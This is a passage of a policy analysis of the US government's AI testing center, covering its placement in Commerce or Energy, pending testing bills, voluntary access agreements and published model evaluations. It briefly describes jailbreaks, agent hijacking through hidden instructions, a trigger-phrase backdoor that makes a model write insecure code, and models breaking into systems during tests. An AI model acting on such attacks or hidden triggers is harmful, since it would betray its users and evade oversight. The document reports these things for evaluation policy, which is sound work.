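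The argument also depends on NIST not sharing what companies tell it. Kelly told CSIS that the institute and BIS belonged to "one government, one Department of Commerce" and learned from each other's work. She meant to reassure listeners that the arrangement was efficient, but a company lawyer could hear a warning, because BIS, unlike NIST, can punish companies, and both agencies answer to the same secretary. Companies will therefore be candid with the center only if they trust the rules on who else sees the results, and an agency's reputation for neutrality can't replace those rules.

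### Testing inside a department that promotes industry

The Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center out of the department for this reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on AI policy. An alarming finding about a leading American model just before its launch would be bad for one of the industries that the secretary is supposed to help. The secretary could protect the industry without falsifying anything, by steering the center toward other subjects, delaying a report, or keeping it private.

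In her San Francisco speech, Raimondo said she wanted the institute to "help industry, not hinder it" and that its work would reduce the risk of overly burdensome regulation. A critic could take this to mean that the office was set up partly to keep regulators away. But she also argued that safety creates trust and that trust leads more people to use AI, which would give Commerce its own reasons to want honest tests. Kelly had made the same argument in July, and Allen illustrated it by saying that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

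But unlike a dangerous car, which puts its buyer at risk, a dangerous model mostly harms people who are not its customers. Commercial pressure therefore gives Commerce a reason to care about reliability and about security flaws that affect customers. Commerce has much less commercial reason to look hard for dangers to everyone else, which the center's national security tests are meant to find.

Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society believes that the conflict affected the institute from the start. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recounts asking the organizers at the November 2023 workshop to have every working group consider bias and discrimination. They didn't do so, and the group on society and technology later became one on safety and security. This is one participant's account of how subjects were chosen, and it doesn't show that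 anyone softened a test result. An interest in national security could also explain the change just as well as an interest in promoting business could.

NIST responded to worries about industry influence by saying that its scientists have the last word. Companies could join its consortium and offer advice, Tabassi told AP News, but "we are the ultimate authors of whatever we produce." That is a fair reply to the fear that companies will write the guidance, but it doesn't address pressure from the commerce secretary, who outranks the scientists. The U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 announcement showed how easily a new secretary could change the center's emphasis without Congress. In it, Howard Lutnick said that national security had too often been a pretext for regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

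Defenders have a better argument when they compare Commerce with other possible hosts, all of which have interests of their own. The NSA might want to use a model that is good at hacking. A licensing agency may grow close to the companies it licenses, and Blumenthal and Hawley expected this, since their plan included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the staff. Commerce also restricts companies as well as promoting them, since BIS regularly stops American firms from making profitable sales abroad. The advocacy group ControlAI wants an independent regulator outside Commerce, which would avoid the department's conflict of interest but would still need protection from industry influence.

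Britain's AI testing institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence across government than the center does, according to Transformer, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This suggests that a testing body without such powers can have influence if the people in charge listen to it. But the British institute also has almost six times the center's funding, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from where each is housed.

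The conflict is most harmful when outsiders can't check the center's work. When the center tests an unreleased model and reports privately, only the company and the government know what it found, and both may prefer that the model launch without public controversy.

### What later events can test

Events can't settle the whole argument. The United States never set up the regulator that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, so nobody can compare what it would have learned with what the center did learn. Several of the claims are predictions, though, and the years since 2023 provide some tests:

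- *Companies share more with a tester that can't punish them.* The agreements of August 2024 and the later ones with other developers are a first test. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a harder one, because Commerce then used its powers against a company that the center was testing. Continued cooperation after that would be difficult to interpret. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), published that July, the reporters concluded that AI companies "need to keep the government happy", so a company might cooperate out of fear.
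- *Technical credibility lasts across administrations.* The relevant events are the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025, the renaming that June, and the changes of director in April and July 2026. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the renaming as a sign of support from both parties. An office can also survive in name while losing its leaders or its influence, so survival alone is a low bar.
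- *Companies decide what the government sees.* This would show in a frontier model that reached the public without outside testing because its developer had declined, or in a dangerous ability that the developer knew about and the center didn't.
- *A promotional department will suppress awkward findings.* The test here is the end of publication of the center's model assessments in June 2026, to which Representative Ro Khanna objected in an August letter to Commerce, Khanna (2026). The reason matters, since a government might also withhold results to keep them from attackers.
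- *NIST can borrow the secrets it lacks.* The main test is the classified cyber benchmarking that the NSA leads under Executive Order 14409, which Lawfare described. The borrowing works if the center's staff can use and question the results, and fails if they only receive a verdict.

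## The Department of Energy's national laboratories as an alternative home

In 2026, some members of the House Science Committee discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to Energy, Defense or State, according to two people who described the talks to Transformer. Energy was attractive because it had national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Transformer's reporter did not expect a move soon. But the idea is older than these talks, and the main bill for compulsory testing of frontier models would also put the testers in Energy.

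### What the laboratories have that NIST lacks

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of the department. The laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in a Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Many of them work on subjects unrelated to weapons, such as batteries or particle physics, but the department still has far more experts with security clearances than NIST does.

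The budget gap is even larger. Congress has given NNSA more than $20 billion a year since fiscal year 2022, mostly for warheads and the plants that make them. The center had about $15 million in 2026, by Transformer's estimate, so adding a thousandth of NNSA's budget would more than double the center's.

In 2024 the laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with Commerce. The best known are El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Seven laboratories also have smaller AI testbeds, machines set aside for trying out new chips and software. Staff also use the testbeds for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. The department has separate machines for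 open, sensitive and classified work.

The laboratories' classified computers matter more for testing than their record-breaking ones, because a tester only has to run a finished model, not train it. If a tester sends a secret question about a nuclear design to a model on its developer's computers, the question leaves the government's control, and employees without clearances might read it in the logs. A laboratory could instead load a copy of the model onto an isolated classified computer, ask the question there, and have a weapons designer grade the answer.

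Testing at the national laboratories only works if the developer hands over a copy of the model or runs one in a classified data center. Neither the Department of Energy nor NIST has a general power to require this.

### Energy's work on AI testing so far

Energy officials were asking for a large role before the Biden administration chose NIST. David Turk, then the deputy secretary, told Congress that the department could develop methods for assessing and red-teaming frontier models, and that its laboratories "work for all the other agencies" (Nextgov, *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*, 2023).

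Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Energy part of what it wanted. Section 4.1(b), printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the department 270 days to develop a plan for its own AI evaluation tools and testbeds and to start carrying it out as far as its budget allowed. The tools had to cover at least six kinds of dangerous output: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day, so that they wouldn't be outdated by the time they were ready. The department was also to develop safeguards against the same dangers and consult AI companies, academics and outside testers. The order didn't give it the power to make companies submit models.

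The order therefore left the government with two testers whose subjects overlapped. Energy and NIST divided the work in their August 2024 memorandum. Energy would lead classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and would also test for chemical and biological ones. Commerce would lead unclassified tests for a longer list of risks, including cyberattack and loss of human control, and would negotiate access with developers on behalf of both departments. Despite its resources, Energy thus planned to reach unreleased models through NIST's relationships with developers.

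The memorandum provided no money and wasn't binding, and either side could leave with 30 days' notice. It cited statutes as its authority, so it didn't automatically end when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. NNSA has tested models both with the center and with companies.

Energy's largest AI program since then is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, mainly to build AI for science. CNN's Eadicicco described a platform that will use federal scientific data to train models and agents, with the laboratories working alongside technology companies. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the program across several agencies, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), and Energy selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions.

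Some of this work involves evaluation, but of a somewhat different kind from the center's. SC Media's *DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory partner on AI testbed* reports that Energy's cybersecurity office and Livermore have built the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which runs attacks on models that users upload. It is meant for utilities, grid operators and their suppliers, as well as AI developers and laboratories. A utility might use it to find out whether an attacker could manipulate a model that helps run the grid, or extract private data from it. A model could do well on such a test and still be very good at helping someone attack the grid. Mjölnir shows that a laboratory can run a testing service for outside companies, but those companies use it to protect themselves.

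### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Two years earlier, they had wanted an independent body to license developers. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation program in which developers would have to take part. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) presented the bill as a way to make companies disclose what they were about to release.

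The bill applies to any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure Biden's order used for its reporting rules. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The bill imposes duties on anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, and these begin when a developer takes steps to start training. A company that heavily adapted another developer's large open-weight model could also be covered.

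The bill would require developers to hand over whatever the program needs on request, including the code, the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and details of how they built and trained the model. This is far more than the center can expect under a voluntary agreement. With the weights, testers could run the model on their own machines and try removing its trained-in refusals.

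A developer that failed to comply could not lawfully release the model, sell it or give outsiders access to it. The bill's only penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, for breaking either rule. At the minimum rate, that comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin a small company, though the largest developers might be able to pay it.

The bill makes release conditional on taking part in the testing. Energy would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no passing score and gives nobody the power to block a release because of a bad result. A developer that had cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and lawfully release the model the next day.

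Even that condition is vague, because the bill doesn't define participation, set a deadline for finishing the tests, or give developers a way to get confirmation that they have complied. A secretary could ask for very little, or could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, in which case the developer would have to wait or risk the daily fine.

Congress would be the main user of the results. Within 360 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators also ask for options, "including potential nationalization", in case AI far beyond human ability seems likely to arise.

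The bill's critics doubt that its testing program would remain a research program. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called it a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would face penalties for withholding information, and predicted that active regulation would follow. That seems fair, since the sponsors want the tests to lead to rules. The review also pointed out that the bill provides no new money. The department would have to pay for classified tests of every large model out of funds Congress gave it for other purposes.

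As of December 2026, the bill had not become law. In September, after AI agents broke into public websites and systems, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

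Other senators were by then negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing whether to let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

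### Bills with a different role for Energy

Earlier bills treated the Department of Energy mainly as a builder of AI. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act in July 2024, and their committee approved an amended version that November. The bill would have required the department to develop "best-in-class" models, set up at least eight research centers and hire at least 500 researchers. It would also have created a program to evaluate AI risks. These risks went well beyond nuclear weapons to include writing malware, deceiving operators and acting against human intentions. Its requirements were mainly for the government rather than companies. The bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

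The TEST AI Act took a more cooperative approach. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations* describes a pilot testbed for developing ways to measure AI systems, in which the laboratories would play a large role. The Department of Energy would have supplied much of the equipment, and NIST would still have helped decide how to measure the systems.

The newest proposal, the ATOMIC Act, is much narrower than Hawley and Blumenthal's. Introduced by Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs on July 27, 2026, it would have NNSA test advanced models only for nuclear risks, such as giving unlawful help with a weapon or producing secret nuclear information. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years.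 These developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the Department of Energy would report to Congress every year for seven years.

An aide to Maloy told KSL (*Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026) that the ATOMIC Act was research and "not putting guardrails on" AI, and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill follows the same order, with compulsory testing first and decisions about limits afterwards. The ATOMIC Act, though, limits the laboratories to assessing a subject they already know better than anyone else.

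### Whether Energy would be a better home

The Department of Energy's security resources are a strong argument for having its laboratories test AI models for nuclear risks, and a reasonable one for biological and chemical risks, which the laboratories also test for. Those resources would matter more under a law that let the government collect model weights. An office holding copies of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and the weapons laboratories have guarded secrets for decades. A developer might object less to sending its weights to Livermore than to a small civilian office.

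The laboratories' existing partnerships are a weaker argument for housing testing there. The laboratories know how to work with AI companies and can run large models, so they could start testing sooner than an office that had to buy its own machines. But many of the partners on the testbed page, such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, supply chips. A supplier that wants its hardware in a government supercomputer has a different relationship with the Department of Energy from a developer that must show the department a model with possible problems a week before launch.

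Secrecy also makes test results harder to act on. Under the 2024 memorandum, Energy would share classified results with Commerce staff only if they had clearances and needed to know. A developer's engineers would face the same restriction. A laboratory might have to tell a company that its model had given a dangerous answer without revealing that answer to most of the engineers who could fix the problem. Those engineers might then block the whole subject, including harmless questions from students.

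Classifying results is probably unavoidable for tests involving nuclear weapons. It makes less sense when a test finds that a model cheats or lies to its users, because publication would let outsiders check the work. Yet the Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for classified testing across the whole program. The laboratories don't have to work in secret, and the department makes more than three million research publications and other items available to the public. But if the center moved into a weapons laboratory, its managers would need a firm rule that results stay unclassified unless somebody gives a specific reason to classify them.

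The laboratories also have little practice in getting competing companies to agree on a voluntary standard, which is NIST's specialty. The Energy Department does set minimum efficiency standards for refrigerators and other appliances, but those are binding and based on electricity use, which is much easier to define than the danger of a model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also have the program estimate the likelihood that a system will seriously erode civil liberties, economic competition or "healthy labor markets", areas in which a weapons laboratory has no obvious expertise.

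Contractors run all but one of the department's 17 laboratories, so most of the people doing the tests would not be federal employees. Contractors can usually pay more than the civil service and hire faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a new contractor-run laboratory for Commerce, arguing that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. But if testing were compulsory, a federal official accountable for the decision should decide whether a developer had broken the law. The law would also have to keep contractors from using one developer's secrets in their work with another.

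The Department of Energy's own stake in AI is the most serious objection to moving the center there. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page, the department wants the Genesis Mission to secure American "technological leadership". *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), also from the department, credits it with billions of dollars in private-sector partnerships. If a laboratory found a serious danger in a partner's model, its report could embarrass the program that the energy secretary most wants to succeed. Lawmakers who want to move the center because Commerce promotes industry would be sending it to a department that both promotes and builds AI.

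In Energy's defense, it plans to use AI around nuclear secrets, so it has good reasons of its own to learn what can go wrong. NIST is also involved in Genesis. It joined in August 2026 through its AI centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), though not through its testing center. Still, two small projects give NIST a much weaker interest in the program than Energy has from running all of it.

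Much of what attracts supporters of stronger testing to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't depend on the Department of Energy. Congress could impose the same duty to hand over materials, with the same fines, but put a different agency in charge. It could then send only the nuclear questions, and perhaps the most sensitive biological ones, to the laboratories. That would use their expertise without making them responsible for every kind of AI risk, but two departments would have to coordinate under deadline pressure before each major release.

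Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something close to this in October 2026. Under her framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check the models continuously. A committee aide said tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, while an outside tester might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text yet and leaves the penalties undecided. But Cantwell, who wants NIST to write the standards, may chair the committee from January 2027, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to that same committee.

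## Getting access to models by voluntary agreement

No bill requiring developers to hand over their models had passed by December 2026, so the center still gets unreleased American models by asking for them. Five companies have signed agreements to provide them. The public knows little about what the companies promised, and most of the center's published test results are for Chinese models, which it could test without an agreement.

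### What the companies signed

The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding, which record how two sides intend to work together, usually without creating legally enforceable duties. NIST described them as a framework for receiving "major new models" from each company, and planned to work closely with Britain's testing institute on its feedback to the companies. NIST didn't define "major", so a company has some room to decide that an upgrade is too small to count.

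The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, after renegotiating the two older ones. Most of what is public about the current terms comes from that announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*:

- The center may test models before and after release, and do research with the developers.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
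- Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the center convenes.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Neither announcement covers how early a developer must provide a model, how long the testers may use it, or who decides whether a result becomes public. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about the testing.

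Six days after the May announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's link to it led to an error message. The link later redirected to the center's own website. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer, whose sources said that the center was still testing frontier models. So the removal probably didn't end the agreements, but outsiders couldn't check whether the terms had changed.

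### A test from beginning to end

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in about a month. To test it before release, the center must first get the developer to sign an agreement. The developer can legally decline, in which case the center cannot test the model until the public can use it.

The center and the developer then have to agree on what to test. The center might want to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and try to break its safeguards. The developer can agree to the cyber tests and decline the rest. It can also keep a model out of the process by using it only inside the company. Some of the center's evaluations covered unreleased models, but NIST has announced no requirement to submit a model that a company doesn't plan to sell.

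The form of access affects what testers can measure. In the simplest arrangement, they use the finished product, sending questions to the developer's computers through an API, the kind of connection a paying customer's software uses. The finished product is the right version for testing whether the safeguards hold, but a poor one for measuring what the model can do, because every refusal looks like an inability to do the task.

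Safeguards come in two layers. System-level safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model itself. A developer can switch off system-level safeguards for a tester fairly easily, but to remove model-level safeguards it has to supply a differently trained version of the model.

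In July 2026 the center, then called CAISI, compared a Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off but their model-level safeguards on, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A spy who stole one of these models and trained away its refusals might therefore get more out of it than the center did. The word "frequently" in the May announcement suggests that developers sometimes remove more safeguards than this, but not always.

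Testers may also want internal information, such as the developer's own test results and training details. For example, a model that solves a difficult hacking puzzle may only be reproducing a solution from its training data, and often only the developer can check. NIST has mentioned "information-sharing" as one purpose of the agreements without specifying what information, so a developer can presumably hold back whatever it considers a trade secret.

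Timing forces a choice between two kinds of bad test. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. If the testers get it a month early, they may examine something different from what the public will use. If they get it three days early, they see the right model but have time only for automated tests. An uplift study usually takes much longer than that. The developer decides which kind of test the center gets, at least under the terms that are public. (A separate voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 asks for a window of 30 days to examine the most cyber-capable models.)

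During the test, the developer still controls the computers that run the model. It can limit how many questions the testers send, and it may be able to read them unless the agreement prevents this. The center can choose its own questions and grading method.

After testing, the center tells the developer what it found. The developer may fix the flaw, dispute the finding, or postpone the fix until after launch. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements", and it has no power to require them.

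NIST requires developers who enter its face recognition tests to accept publication of their results, but the announcements of the AI agreements don't mention any such duty. There is a decent reason to omit it, since a report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets. But if developers can refuse publication, they can take part without risking a bad public score.

### What is public about tests of American models

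The most detailed reports on pre-deployment tests date from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests on both models and compared the results with those of models already on the market.

For o1, the American testers used 40 public hacking puzzles, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 45 percent of them, while the best older model solved 35 percent. In the Claude test, they tried jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited, and they published both reports only after the developers had released the models.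 Current models are far better at hacking, so the scores are of historical interest. The reports are still useful as examples of what the center can publish about an American model without apparent harm to anyone.

The best public evidence that testing leads to fixes is OpenAI's September 2025 description of two flaws that the center had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on its user's behalf. Each flaw was harmless by itself, but the testers combined them with agent hijacking, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. This allowed them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

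Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had given the American and British testers several versions of its safeguards, including some with protections removed. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many forbidden questions, and Anthropic then redesigned part of its defenses. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to write about flaws they fixed than about flaws they left alone. Even so, the ChatGPT Agent case is hard to dismiss, because the center was the first to find a flaw that an attacker could have used, and it did so without a subpoena.

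After that, the public record includes little about the center's tests of American models. The only pre-deployment reports on these models in NIST's list of the center's publications up to November 2026 are the two from 2024. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so outsiders have seen results from a small fraction of its work with developers. Transformer looked at the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable in 2026, and found multiple vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to the center. This could mean the center found less, or that it had asked the companies to keep its findings private.

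The center has continued to publish tools and guidance, which need less cooperation. In October 2026 it and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and they weren't noticeably more careful when the risk was high and the benefit low. The scores show how much chemistry a model can explain to a beginner, but not whether the beginner could make anything.

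Other recent guidance covers the testing process itself. In November the center published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. This had become an urgent subject, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organizations' systems during tests. The same month the center released its draft guide to uplift studies. In July an international network of testing institutes, which includes the center and nine counterparts, had completed its first guidance on evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (UK AISI is the British institute.)

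Common methods could make the voluntary agreements work somewhat better, because a developer that accepts a method in advance will find it harder to dispute a bad result later. Jake Taylor, who helped establish the center, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) and argues for public, standardized tests. But models can memorize public questions, which is why Scale kept the DualChem questions private. Publishing the method while keeping the questions private is probably the best compromise available.

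### Chinese models that anyone can download

The center's work on Chinese models is much easier to follow. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as those built on the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates". The Commerce Department wants to promote American products, so it had an obvious interest in that result, but that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

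In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same score, which showed it had set the model up properly. Then it ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had chosen the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

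One of the nine, PortBench, was a private test that the center built. A model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden checks show whether the new version works. V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of advanced mathematics problems, their scores were closer, at 97 and 100 percent.

To combine such different scores, the center borrows a method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

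*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores and converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5's ability came out at 1,260 and V4's at 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

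CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched models that were only about two months old. An independent tester should be able to settle such disagreements, and CAISI could because it had both the model and a test that DeepSeek had never seen.

Later reports found smaller gaps. The center judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, against 57 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks the center checked for refusals, so a criminal who didn't state their intentions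 could have used it freely.

Other testers could check this result. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and put it four to seven months behind the cyber frontier, with the larger gap on long attacks. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the center found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own tests got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone who doubts its figures can download the model and test it.

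### What depends on the developer's consent

When the center has a model's weights, it decides when to start testing, how many times to repeat a test and when to stop. It could also train the model to stop refusing requests, though it chose not to for GLM-5.2. This applies regardless of the developer's nationality. The 2025 comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which the center could have tested without any agreement. When an American developer keeps a model on its own computers, the center needs the developer's cooperation at almost every stage.

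The test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how testing can be limited when a model's weights aren't available. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, reported on it on July 23, before the weights were due. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

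Even with partial access, the testers got useful results. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11, and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The practice network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. The results appeared in only a week and were detailed enough for a defender to use.

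Testing without consent is also seriously limited, because the center can download a model only after the developer has published it. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners it had chosen examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The center published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out, by which time nobody could recall them. The center therefore depends on the developer for access before release, when its findings could still make a difference.

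Even with a model's weights, testers can miss some of its behavior. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the behavior of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a request contains a particular phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase might run thousands of ordinary questions without noticing. A Chinese developer would know the phrase but has even less reason than an American one to tell the center.

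The lack of published results on American models may be partly the government's choice, not only the companies'. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models but gave no comparable instruction for unreleased American ones. The administration also stopped the center from publishing assessments in June 2026, though reports on Chinese models were appearing again by mid-July.

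### How voluntary access goes wrong

An agreement can fail while both sides still call it a success. The table lists the main ways this could happen, with signs an outsider might notice.

| Failure | Signs | Public record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late or limited access | Very short tests, few kinds of test, or a tested version that differs from the released one | The center left out some tests of Kimi K3. It tested three American models with their trained-in refusals on. No test dates are public for most American models. |
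| Non-participation | A frontier model comes out and neither the developer nor the center mentions a government test | Five American developers have signed. The announcements don't name Meta. |
| Results withheld | Far more completed tests than published reports | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and two pre-deployment reports on American models |
| Fixes not made | Users or other testers find the same flaw after release | OpenAI and Anthropic described fixes in 2025. Little is public about later findings. |

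Most of these signs appear only if the developer or the center chooses to disclose something. When a new model comes out with no mention of the center, the developer may have refused the test, or the center may have completed it without announcing it. Similarly, if a developer doesn't fix a flaw the test found and no attacker finds it, the public won't learn that the test had no effect.

The center could remove much of this uncertainty without publishing dangerous details. For each released model, it could list when testers got access, which version they used, which subjects they covered and whether the developer fixed what they found. Developers might object to some entries, but they could hardly argue that a start date is a trade secret. Without such a list, the number of evaluations is weak evidence of good testing, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*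 (2026) suggests. Forty short tests of finished products could teach the government less than five long tests of models with their safeguards off.

### The reply that everyone signed

Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that the feared refusals didn't happen. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that with the May 2026 agreements, every major American frontier developer was taking part. The center did this with a small staff and no law behind it, and through a change of administration. A bill for compulsory testing would have taken years to reach the same five companies, if Congress had passed it at all.

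This is good evidence against the prediction that companies would stay away. Whether the list is complete depends on who counts as a frontier developer, since Meta also builds large general-purpose models. Since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, it has been harder to tell how voluntary participation is.

The quality of access is also hard to judge from the signatures, because a company can honor its agreement by offering a finished model a few days before launch. Google DeepMind and xAI did not sign until more than 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI, and both released several frontier models in the meantime. If the center tested any of those models before release, it has not published the results.

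## Keeping compulsory reporting apart from voluntary testing

A voluntary agreement covers only the models that a developer chooses to offer for testing. For almost 15 months, the government could also learn about other models because Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their largest ones to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), while testing at NIST stayed voluntary.

### The split inside the Commerce Department

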